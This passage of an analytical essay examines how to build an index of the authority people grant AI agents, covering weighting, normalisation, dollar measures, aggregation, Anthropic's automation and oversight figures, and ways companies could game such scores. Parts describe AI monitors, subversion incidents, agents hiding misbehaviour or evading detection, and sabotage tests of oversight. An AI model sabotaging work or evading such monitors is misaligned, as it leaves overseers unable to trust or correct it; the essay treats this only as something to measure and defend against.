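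The Human Development Index had a similar problem. In 2010, the United Nations replaced its arithmetic mean of health, education and income with a geometric mean, so that strength in one would not fully make up for weakness in another. Zimbabwe had the lowest score, and its income was so low that extra years of life added almost nothing to the product. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that Zimbabwe's life expectancy would have had to exceed 150 years for it to reach the score of the next country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. The formula's implicit value for an extra year of life was about $0.50 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

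Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research group, preferred Satya Chakravarty's alternative, which adds the components but still limits how far one can replace another. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a reply in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, agreed that the alternative made more sensible trade-offs, but found that the official index produced more sensible rankings. It therefore seems wise to check both the trade-offs a formula implies and the rankings it produces.

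The choice of mean matters less when the ingredients rise and fall together. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, recalculated the 2010 Human Development Index with an arithmetic mean and found that its three parts still had about equal influence. Countries with high incomes also tend to have long lives and good schools. There is no good reason to expect the same of AI agents, because owners often watch an agent more closely when it handles more money. An index of authority would therefore probably depend more on its formula than the Human Development Index does.

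On balance, it seems right to multiply by unsupervised action if someone has first adjusted that figure to account for approvals that nobody reads, for example by using the decoys described earlier. Without that adjustment, an arithmetic mean is safer, because it at least keeps the payments agent's score from falling close to zero.

### Putting dollars and permissions on one scale

The scores so far came from a rater. An index that covers thousands of agents would have to calculate them from data, which means converting dollars, hours and counts to a common scale. The usual method is min-max normalisation:

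score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose three agents can spend at most $100, $10,000 and $1 million a day. Their scores would be 0, about 0.01 and 1. The middle agent can spend a hundred times as much as the first but gets nearly the same score, because the largest limit sets the top of the scale. If somebody then deployed an agent with a limit of $100 million, the score of the $1 million agent would fall from 1 to about 0.01, although its own limit hadn't changed.

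Taking logarithms first, as the score for open-source packages does, would spread the three agents evenly, at 0, 0.5 and 1. After the $100 million agent was added, the $1 million agent would still score 0.67. Zero has no logarithm, though, so builders usually add 1 to every value in case some agents have no budget.

Taking logarithms also changes compensability. The OECD points out that adding the logarithms of quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. If a builder takes logarithms just to make the numbers manageable and then takes an ordinary average, the result behaves like a geometric mean of the raw data. A tenfold cut in the number of unsupervised actions could then cancel a tenfold increase in spending.

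Builders can also use ranks, which extreme values don't distort. But ranks, like the shares in the Basel score for banks, stay the same if every agent's budget doubles.

#### Numbers that only give an order

Waghmare and Sufi's five reversibility classes, from R0 (no change) to R4 (no recovery), only give an order, so more than one numerical scale fits them. One builder might assign them 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Another builder, who considers R4 much worse than the other classes, might assign 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

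An agent whose actions are all in R3 can be compared with one whose actions are split evenly between R1 and R4.

- On the first scale, the averages are 0.75 and 0.625, so the first agent's actions look harder to reverse.
- On the second scale, the averages are 0.5 and 0.55, so the second agent's do.

The classification doesn't show which builder is right, because it ranks R4 as worse than R3 without measuring how much worse. A more complicated formula wouldn't add that information. An index can avoid the problem by reporting the share of actions in each class or an agent's worst class, since neither depends on the numbers a builder assigns. Time to recovery would be better still, because four hours is twice as long as two, but few people record it.

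### Who sets the weights?

Equal weights are the most common choice. The OECD warns that they can hide a lack of evidence about which indicator matters more. Each ingredient's share of the total also depends on how the builder groups the indicators. Suppose an index has six indicators of access, because access is the easiest ingredient to measure, and one for each of the other three ingredients. If all nine indicators count equally, access gets two thirds of the weight. To avoid this, the builder would have to average the six access indicators into one score before combining it with the others.

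Experts can also set the weights. In a "budget allocation", each expert gets a fixed number of points, say 100, to distribute among the indicators. The OECD considers this suitable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, since people struggle to compare more than that. Four ingredients are well within the limit. But the experts would probably disagree. For example, a bank supervisor might give most of the points to resources and a security engineer might give most to access, and the average might represent neither view.

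Setting the weights statistically avoids such arguments. Principal components analysis finds combinations of indicators that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible, so it tends to give little weight to an indicator that isn't correlated with the others. The OECD stresses that these weights correct for overlap between indicators and don't measure their importance. If breadth of access and unsupervised action rose together across thousands of agents while irreversibility varied independently, the method could give irreversibility almost no weight, even though it is a large part of why people worry about the other two.

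Wydick (2026), in a guide for economists on building indices, complains that convention and precedent often drive the choice of how to combine ingredients. This is a particular risk for AI agents because the nearest precedents are security scores, which have a different purpose.

#### Equal weights, unequal influence

An indicator's influence on the ranking also depends on its variance (a measure of spread), not just its weight. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who scores staff by averaging their marks for publications, teaching and administration, which gives all three the same weight. If the variance is seven times as large for publications as for each of the others, and the three are unrelated, publications account for about 78% of the variance in the final scores, and teaching and administration for about 11% each.

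The dean could rescale the three measures so that they vary equally. But suppose teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both. Publications would then have only about a third as much influence on the total score as teaching, because people who score high on teaching also tend to score high on administration.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by asking how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one could hold that indicator fixed. In symbols:

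Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here y is the index, xᵢ is the indicator, E(y | xᵢ) is the average index score among items with a given value of the indicator, and V is the variance. When they applied this to published indices, the results often differed greatly from the stated weights:

- In the Sustainable Society Index, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" each had a weight of two sevenths. Holding the first fixed would reduce the variance by 67%, and holding the second fixed would reduce it by only 9%.
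- In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but the four indicators had roughly equal influence because they were strongly correlated.

The same could easily happen with an index of authority. Suppose the four ingredients are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 25%, but the standard deviation of unsupervised action is 0.3 and that of each of the others is 0.1. Unsupervised action would then account for 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 75% of the index's variance. The index would mostly rank agents by how closely people supervise them, although readers would take it for a balanced measure of authority.

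Adjusting the weights may not give each ingredient its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues tried this for five indices. For four of them, matching the influence the developers had stated would have required some negative weights, so that a better performance on an indicator lowered the score. It is more realistic to publish each ingredient's actual influence next to its weight.

Changing the weights also can't rank the refund agent first under a weighted arithmetic mean. It scores 0.4 on all four ingredients, and the average of the coding and payments agents' scores is at least that high on each one (0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45). So whatever the weights, at least one of those two agents will beat it. Someone who thinks the refund agent holds the most authority, because it alone sends money out without anyone checking, has to change the formula or the scores.

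### Testing the ranking

The OECD recommends two kinds of test before anyone publishes an index. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the scores and ranks move when the builder's choices vary within reason. Sensitivity analysis identifies which choice caused most of the movement. The choices to test include which indicators to use, how to fill in missing data, how to normalise, and which weights and formula to use.

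Here is a small version for the three agents, with one change in each row:

| Change | Order by arithmetic mean | Order by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Payments, coding, refund | Refund, coding, payments |
| Refund agent's irreversibility is 0.9 instead of 0.4 | Refund, payments, coding | Refund, coding, payments |
| Payments agent's unsupervised rate is 0.2 instead of 0 | Payments, coding, refund | Payments, refund, coding |
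| Leave out breadth | Payments, refund, coding | Refund, coding, payments |
| Unsupervised rate counts double | Coding, then a tie | Refund, coding, payments |

The change in the second row moves the refund agent from last to first under the arithmetic mean, and it is easy to defend because both companies have to ask someone for their money back. The geometric mean looks more stable mainly because the zero keeps the payments agent at the bottom. Once that score changes, the payments agent goes from last to first.

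A computer can also draw the weights at random. In a version the OECD describes, it draws each weight between 0 and 1, divides the weights by their sum, and repeats this 10,000 times. For three agents, one can calculate the result exactly. Under the arithmetic mean, the payments agent comes first for 63% of draws, the coding agent for 37% and the refund agent for none. It would be accurate to report that the payments agent usually ranks first, depending on the weights, but a league table with that agent at number one would not show this uncertainty.

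Tests of established indices have found similar problems. Ravallion cites an analysis of the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Georgia ranked 18th, but allowing for uncertainty, its rank could plausibly have been anywhere from 11th to 59th. The researchers could identify the best and worst countries fairly confidently but say little about the order in between. They suggested publishing broad groups instead of exact ranks.

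Changes in scores over time can also depend on the choice of weights. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) assume that people have agreed on a minimum and maximum weight for each component, then check whether a result holds for all the weights in between. They found that more than two thirds of countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 were not robust by this test. For AI agents, testing changes would matter even more than testing the ranking, since the main purpose of the index is to show whether authority is growing.

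Changing an index's weights can substantially change the decisions based on it, even when the old and new scores correlate closely. The high correlations that index builders often cite to defend their weights are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Ravallion compared two versions of an index that the World Bank uses to allocate aid, one with equal weights and one that emphasises governance. Their correlation was 0.96, but switching from equal weights to the governance version would have raised aid by at least 20% for 16 of the 77 countries and cut it by at least 20% for 15 others, because the allocation formula magnifies small differences.

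### Counting dollars instead

It is possible to avoid weights and common scales by measuring authority in natural units. For an agent that handles money, one such measure is:

actions per day × unsupervised share × irreversible share × average value per action

Take a larger retailer whose refund agent has the same limit of $200 per refund. It makes 10,000 refunds a day, and staff approve one in ten beforehand. In 5% of cases, the retailer would have no way to recover the money if the refund turned out to be a mistake. The average refund is $40. The calculation goes:

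10,000 × 0.9 × 0.05 × $40 = $18,000 a day

In ordinary use, the retailer trusts the agent to send out $18,000 a day in refunds that no person approves and nobody could get back. This figure is not a loss, since most of the refunds are presumably correct. If 1% were mistaken, the retailer would lose $180 a day.

The ceiling is $2 million a day, which the agent would send out if all 10,000 refunds were for $200. This figure matters if an attacker takes over the agent, assuming that the account holds enough money, that staff approve whatever reaches them and that the customers who receive the money disappear. The ceiling measures granted authority and is about 111 times the earlier figure, which measures exercised authority. Averaging the two would produce a number with no clear meaning.

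#### When the shares aren't independent

The multiplication is only valid if the shares are independent, meaning that staff are no more likely to approve an irreversible refund than any other. Irreversible refunds must also have the same average value as the rest. The same four averages are compatible with very different totals:

- Staff might deliberately review all 500 irreversible refunds, since they approve 1,000 a day. The true figure would then be $0.
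- Staff might review only reversible refunds. All 500 irreversible ones would then go out unsupervised, and at $40 each they would come to $20,000.
- The irreversible refunds might also be the largest. At $200 each, they would come to $100,000.

A company with a log of individual refunds can avoid the assumption by adding up the value of every refund that was both unsupervised and irreversible. The formula is more useful for outsiders, who may know only the averages and should give their result as a range.

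#### What the dollar measure gets right and wrong

Multiplication is easier to justify here than for scores from 0 to 1. If the number of refunds doubles and nothing else changes, the amount of money doubles, so no one has to decide how many points the increase is worth. A zero is also easy to interpret. If a person approves every payment, the amount paid without approval is zero.

The measure still needs accurate data on supervision. Suppose the payments agent prepares 400 payments a day, averaging $2,000, and 5% of the money would be unrecoverable. On paper, the approver reviews every payment, so the figure is $0. If the approver catches only one decoy in eight, then by the same crude adjustment as before, seven eighths of the payments count as unsupervised, and the figure becomes 400 × 0.875 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $35,000 a day. Publishing both figures would show how much the result depends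 on the approver's attention.

The measure reflects breadth of access only through the actions an agent takes. If the retailer gave its refund agent access to 40 more systems and the agent never used them, the $18,000 wouldn't change. The ceiling should rise, but it will only do so if someone works out what the agent could do in those systems.

The bigger limitation of scoring in dollars is that many actions have no price. The coding agent would score $0, since a backup restores its repository, and so would an agent that sends patients their test results. Choosing a dollar value for a misdirected medical letter would raise the same dispute as choosing weights. It seems better to count such actions in their own units, such as irreversible messages sent per day without approval, or hours needed to restore deleted records. That gives several figures, which raises the question of whether to combine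 them at all.

### Index or dashboard?

Ravallion calls an index a "mashup index" when its builder is free to choose the components and weights, limited only by the available data. He contrasts this with gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up goods and services at their market prices. Economists argue about GDP, but a body of theory explains why prices are reasonable weights. The dollar measure for refunds resembles GDP in this respect, while an average of four scores for breadth, irreversibility, resources and unsupervised action is a mashup.

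Ravallion's most damaging criticism concerns hidden trade-offs. Every composite index implies that some amount of one thing is worth some amount of another, and builders rarely work out what those amounts are. Suppose an authority index gives its four ingredients equal weights, measures spending ceilings on the logarithmic scale from $100 to $1 million, and measures unsupervised action as a share from 0 to 1. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds 0.25 to the score for resources. The index would therefore treat these changes as equal:

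- raising an agent's ceiling from $100 to $1,000 a day
- raising it from $100,000 to $1 million a day
- removing human approval from a quarter of the agent's actions

Few people would agree to that if asked directly. The example doesn't prove that every index is bad, since a builder could publish these equivalences and revise the weights until they looked reasonable. But the Human Development Index kept equal weights for health, education and income for 20 years despite public debate, so that revision may not happen.

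A second criticism is that the components are usually more useful for decisions than the combined score. Suppose two agents both score 0.5, but one has a huge budget and careful approvals, while the other has a small budget and no approvals. The first agent's owner could reduce its authority by cutting its budget, and the second's by adding a reviewer. The score doesn't help either owner choose. Ravallion makes the same point about poverty: a government needs to know whether a district lacks income or services before deciding what to send there.

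A combined score can also encourage people to make whatever change improves it with the least effort. A minister in a developing country told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to fix the country's low Doing Business rank quickly. The minister improved the rank markedly with a few simple legal changes, but readily admitted that they were unlikely to do much for the country's development. An AI company under pressure to lower its authority score might remove dozens of permissions that its agents never use.

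These criticisms favour a dashboard, a set of separate indicators that people read side by side. But a dashboard allows selective reporting. Suppose that over a year, the average spending limit for a company's agents falls by 10%, the number of unsupervised actions triples and the share of actions that are irreversible halves. The company could report the first and third changes and a critic the second, and both would be telling the truth. Readers would have to combine the figures themselves, probably with less care than an index builder would.

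The dollar measure settles this dispute for the part that involves money. If the average payment fell in line with the limit, and again assuming independence, the unsupervised and irreversible total rose by 35% (3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35). This calculation doesn't need an index with arbitrary weights, because the quantities multiply naturally.

The OECD lists several advantages of composite indices that don't depend on perfect weights. They are easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, they can show progress over time, and they attract attention from the press and politicians. Ravallion accepts some of this. He credits the Human Development Index with making people aware of aspects of welfare that income misses, and he concludes that such indices should be kept but need clearer warnings and more scrutiny. The attention argument has some force for AI agents, because their permissions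 currently get much less coverage than their test results. But attention is only useful if the score changes because authority has changed, and the tests above suggest that a single score could easily change because one rater's opinion did.

A dashboard therefore seems the better default. It would use dollar measures for actions that have a price and counts for the rest. If a publisher also wants a composite score, the best precedent may be two OECD websites that Ravallion recommends, one on gender and one on quality of life. The gender site lets visitors change the weights and immediately see the new ranking. On a similar page for AI agents, the bank supervisor and the security engineer could each use their own weights and see whether they disagree about any particular agent.

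## How could the total be tracked across agents and over time?

Suppose a country has 100 AI agents with an average authority score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A year later, it has 1,000 agents with an average score of 0.2. The total has quadrupled from 50 to 200, even though the mean has fallen. A government that looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that people were trusting AI with less authority overall.

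To compare other measures, suppose that 80 of the original agents scored 0.4 and 20 scored 0.9, and that a year later 875 scored 0.1 and 125 scored 0.9. Suppose also that three companies supplied the underlying models. The agents built on each company's models held 50%, 30% and 20% of the total authority in the first year, and 40%, 30% and 30% in the second.

| Measure | First year | Second year |
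|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 200 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 90th percentile | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agents scoring above 0.8 | 20 | 125 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index by model provider | 3,800 | 3,400 |
| Authority of agents on the largest provider's models | 25 | 80 |

The 90th percentile, the score that separates the top tenth of agents from the rest, is unchanged because the most powerful agents are no more powerful than before. But there are six times as many of them, so a regulator concerned about such agents should count those above a fixed score instead. The concentration index has fallen because the three providers' shares are more equal, but the authority that depends on the largest provider has more than tripled.

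The total is the natural measure of whether AI systems hold more authority than before, but it is also the hardest measure to justify.

### What a total assumes

A total of 200 is meaningful only if five agents that score 0.2 hold as much authority as two that score 0.5. Few scoring methods could meet that condition. On the logarithmic scale from the previous section, an agent that can spend $10,000 a day scores 0.5 and one that can spend $1 million scores 1. Two agents of the first kind would add up to 1, although together they can spend only $20,000. A hundred agents that can each spend $100 a day would add nothing to the total, although together they could spend $10,000. It makes more sense to add up the dollars first and convert the result to a scale afterwards, if at all.

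The scale also has to stay fixed. If each year's scores were relative to that year's most powerful agent, the totals of 50 and 200 would be in different units.

Even with good units, adding up what each agent can reach counts shared access more than once. Suppose a company's three agents all use the same login for the billing system. One can also reach email, another can reach orders, and the third can reach orders and payroll. Their individual totals add up to seven systems, but together they can reach only four. Adding up spending limits can also overstate the total. The ten agents in the first section share a $10,000 account. If each had a $3,000 limit, the limits would add up to $30,000, but the agents could spend only a third of that. If only two agents used the account, they could spend $6,000. The most that agents sharing an account can spend is the smaller of its balance and the sum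 of their limits.

Actions don't overlap like this. If each of the three agents makes 100 unsupervised changes a day in the billing system, the total is 300 changes a day. An index should therefore count each system and account once but add up all the agents' actions.

Delegation makes actions harder to count. Suppose a purchasing agent asks a payments agent to pay 500 invoices. Each agent logs 500 actions, for a total of 1,000, but the company has made only 500 payments. Counting only actions that change something outside the agents would avoid this double counting. The record should also name the agent that started each action. Otherwise, the purchasing agent would appear to have no authority, even though it decides what to buy.

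### Agents that fail together

Two groups of agents can have the same total but very different worst days. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, so on average one does. If the mistakes are independent, ten or more agents will make one on the same day about once in 13 million days.

Now suppose that all 100 agents run on the same model, which has a hidden flaw. On one day in a hundred, something triggers the flaw and every agent makes the same mistake. The average is still one mistake a day, but the mistakes arrive a hundred at a time. Staff who could correct one bad payment a day might not be able to stop a hundred before the money is gone.

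An index could account for this by reporting the largest amount of authority that depends on any one model. Grouping by provider, as in the table above, is easier but less exact, because a flaw in the latest model may not affect companies using an older version. An outage at the provider could still stop companies on every version. Agents on different models can also fail together if they share a browser tool or a login system, so ideally the index would repeat the calculation for shared tools and systems.

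### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic already publishes a measure of this general kind for its own operations. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

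The first of these is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype. Its unit is a share of Anthropic's AI R&D work, and it uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains, it would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person.

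Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude's role changed, because a task adds nothing to the figure until it reaches AL4 and then counts in full. If much of the work was already close to AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work to AL4. The share of work at each level is therefore more informative than the AL4 figure alone. In August, at least 64% of the work was at AL3, so the index could easily jump again.

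#### What counts as a quarter of the work?

The percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. Epoch AI has published a first attempt at a list of AI R&D tasks, with more than sixty tasks in six categories and a 0 to 5 automation rating for each task. If all tasks counted equally, a weekly chore that takes an hour would matter as much as a task that takes up half of everyone's time.

Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them can make the index understate AI's authority when AI saves time, although such weights seem fairer. Suppose a laboratory's staff work 1,000 hours a week, 600 of them on coding. AI then takes the lead in coding, and staff need only 100 hours a week to supervise it. Their other work still takes 400 hours, so coding falls from 60% of their time to 20%. If coding is the only task AI leads, the index would show 20% instead of the 60% that the original weights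 would give. Keeping the weights from the starting year would solve this, but they would gradually go out of date.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" more generally, because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a laboratory might have agents run a thousand minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. The share of work that AI leads would rise, even if people still did everything they used to do.

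#### Claude as the rater

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the evidence came from Slack messages and other internal records. If a new version of Claude rates AI's contribution higher than the last version would have, the index will rise even if nothing else has changed. Anthropic could check for this by having each new version rate the same archive of old work, and by having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

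Even a perfectly accurate rating would not measure authority, because AL4, like most autonomy levels, does not account for what a task can change. The same AL4 rating could apply whether Claude is leading the cleanup of a test script or the launch of an expensive training run.

#### A billion decisions

Anthropic's figures on oversight are closer to a measure of authority. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made that month. If all of those came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. This seems to be the nearest thing to a public figure for an organisation's rate of AI action, although it doesn't separate decisions to change something from decisions only to read it.

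Counting the agents at work at one time is a sensible choice, because the number started each day depends on how long each one runs. If each agent ran for ten minutes, the platform would start about 4.3 million a day. An index based on daily starts would double if agents finished in half the time, even with the same number at work at any one time.

An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. It blocked roughly 21,000 decisions over the month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that it reviews 50 to 100 million a week and sends about one in every one or two million to a person.

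Staff presumably see many more while supervising their own agents. But the figures don't show how many decisions a person approved beforehand, which is the number an authority index would need most.

#### What outsiders could check

Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor these metrics with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests what the public might learn from such an arrangement. Anthropic shared extensive private data for the assessment with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and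 researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but differed on one important point. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of an earlier report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

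If people with much the same data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, an auditor should recalculate a published index from the private records, not just give it general approval. The auditor should then publish both the original and recalculated figures, which would reveal very little to competitors.

### Permissions and oversight as metrics

A permission list would measure authority more directly than a share of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes it as one of 14 metrics. Some of these track AI's progress or a company's spending. The table lists the ones most relevant to authority.

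| Metric | What the company records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Which actions AI may take, and what human approval each one needs | Practice may differ from the list |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to each major decision, and who oversaw it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including review of AI's output | Hours don't show how closely people read |
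| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI's work, what review it had, and when someone found them | Some defects stay hidden |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | AI may evade detection |

The list would cover actions such as changing live code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each, the company would report the usual approval rule and any notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues consider this fairly easy, since a company that uses agents has to set these rules anyway.

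One could track the total over time by counting the consequential actions on the list that AI may take without approval. Suppose a company lists 40 actions, and AI may take 6 of them alone in January and 10 in July. The count has risen by four, but readers would also need to know which four, because permission to deploy a model matters far more than permission to rename a folder. The list would also have to stay the same between dates. If somebody split "change live code" into one entry for each of 50 programs, the count could rise by 49 without AI gaining any authority.

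The survey of high-stakes decisions captures authority that an agent's permissions don't show. After a decision such as launching a training run, staff would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted mostly unchanged. An agent with no permission to launch anything could still be deciding what the company trains next if people nearly always accept its advice.

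Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics are most useful in combination. For example, a company's permission list for its AI agents might stay the same all year while its staff spend half as long on each review and find twice as many defects after release. The agents would then have more authority in practice. The company could also test its oversight directly by instructing an AI system to sabotage an experiment in a realistic copy of the company's environment and recording how often someone notices.

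Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, so they can give only a late warning. They were also designed for AI developers. A permission list or a survey of major decisions would work about as well at a bank or a hospital, but someone there would have to decide which actions and decisions to include.

### Who holds the data?

The data needed for an economy-wide total are in several places, and each holder has only part of the picture.

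| Holder | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model and the tools an agent calls | The customer's approval rules and the actual effect of a call |
| Identity system, which issues logins and permissions | Which accounts exist and what they may access | Whether an agent or a person is using an account, if they share it |
| Payment network | Amounts, dates and recipients | Whether AI chose the payment and whether anyone reviewed it |
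| Deploying organisation | Potentially all of these | Anything it doesn't log |

When the refund agent from the first section issues a $40 refund, the model provider can see a call to a refund tool, and the card network can see $40 going to a customer. Only the retailer knows that nobody approved the refund. Anthropic can't reliably link requests into sessions, and it notes that model providers also have limited visibility into how their customers build agents.

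Combining these records would require each agent to have the same identifier in all of them. This would prevent double counting and make delegation much easier to trace. It would also let anyone who held the combined records follow a company's business in detail, so the matching should probably happen inside the deploying organisation, which already has the right to see the data.

Developers publish little that would fill the gaps. Of the 30 agent products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, the latest edition, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Better disclosure by developers would solve only part of the problem, because customers decide which accounts and budgets an agent gets.

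#### What the law requires

The most relevant law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Chan and colleagues point out that it requires large developers of the most advanced models to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. A developer might include its agents' permissions in the description, but the law doesn't require a list of them.

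No law appears to require companies in general to report their agents' permissions, spending limits or approval rules. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, but that figure does not show what agents may do with the finished model. The registers that financial firms keep under DORA are more useful because they link technology suppliers to the functions that depend on them, but they describe contracts rather than permissions.

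Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Their candidates for reporting include AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents and the use of computing power. Permission lists are not among them, although they recommend these lists to companies as one of the easiest places to start. A detailed list could reveal weaknesses in a company's security, but a high-level summary, such as whether AI can change live code without approval, would be less sensitive. Such a summary seems a reasonable first request for a government to make.

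### Keeping the series comparable

An index that runs for years will have to change its method. For example, the set of public tools that Stein counted is growing fast, and new kinds of tool may not fit the old categories. If a publisher simply adds a category, the total will jump even though no agent has gained any authority.

When statisticians who measure inflation change their method, they run the old and new methods side by side for a period. Suppose the old method gives a total of 200 in December, and a new method that includes browser tools gives 260 for the same month. A year later, the new method gives 286, a rise of 10%, so the publisher extends the old series by 10%, to 220. Individual agents also need a new score whenever someone changes their tools, credentials or limits. An automatic alert from the identity system could catch such a change the same day.

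Nobody can examine every agent, and a simple random sample works badly when a few agents hold most of the authority. If a company has 10,000 agents and only ten can pay from its main account, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. A better method is to examine every agent whose spending limit or access exceeds a set threshold and sample only from the rest.

An outside evaluator should also sample dates, drawing several weeks at random and announcing them only after they have passed. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety work comes from a single week in July. That week may have been typical, but a company that chooses its own week could pick a flattering one.

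An agent's logs can contain private information, such as medical records, salaries and customers' messages. Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer fixed questions about anonymised transcripts, partly to find out how much autonomy people gave it. A hospital could do the same with its own logs and publish only the totals. Outsiders couldn't check the answers, so the hospital should also test the method on invented records with known answers.

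An industry total can still reveal a company's confidential figure. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. The publisher would need to set a minimum number of contributors and should withhold any total that comes mostly from one company.

### Lowering the score without lowering authority

If a high score brings stricter rules or bad publicity, companies will look for ways to lower it, as banks do before year-end. They would have many more options than banks because reorganising software costs very little.

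Splitting an agent is probably the simplest way to change the scores without changing what AI can do. Suppose an agent can issue refunds, change orders, edit prices, pay suppliers and delete customer records, and scores 0.8. Its owner replaces it with five agents that each have one of these permissions and each score 0.3. The mean falls from 0.8 to 0.3, while the total rises from 0.8 to 1.5. Neither change reflects the company's exposure, since AI can still do the same five things. Scoring the combined permissions of all the agents one organisation controls would give the same result before and after the split.

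Splitting an agent can improve security if each part has its own login and the parts can't call each other, because an attacker who hijacks one part gains only one permission. The organisation could get some credit for such a split by reporting the largest reach of any single agent alongside the combined reach of all its agents.

Here are some other methods, with a countermeasure for each:

| Method | Why authority stays the same | Countermeasure |
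|---|---|---|
| Deploy hundreds of trivial agents | The mean falls, but the powerful agents remain | Publish the total and the number of agents above a fixed score |
| Add an approver who clicks through every request | Nobody examines the actions | Plant harmless decoys and adjust for those the approver misses |
| Put 1,000 deletions in one script | The log shows one action | Count the records changed, not the commands |
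| Have the agent "recommend" actions that another program carries out automatically | The recommendation works as a command | Follow each recommendation to its effect |
| Run the agent under an employee's login | Its actions look like a person's | Require separate logins for agents, and check for actions at inhuman speed |
| Move the agent to a contractor | It still controls the company's money and data | Assign authority to the owner of the affected assets, whoever runs the agent |
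| Remove permissions just before the reporting date | The owner restores them the next day | Report the average and the peak from a log of every change |

Most of these countermeasures need logs that the company can't edit and an outsider who can inspect them. Without these, an index would reward companies that keep poor records. Scorers could discourage this by giving any agent without a log the highest score its credentials would allow and labeling that score as an assumption.

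An AI developer might want a higher score to show investors how much its customers trust its agents, and might count every trivial task as one that AI "leads". Chan and colleagues worry about the opposite, that developers may understate automation because they fear government intervention. The same developer could have both motives in different years, so auditors should check for both overstatement and understatement.
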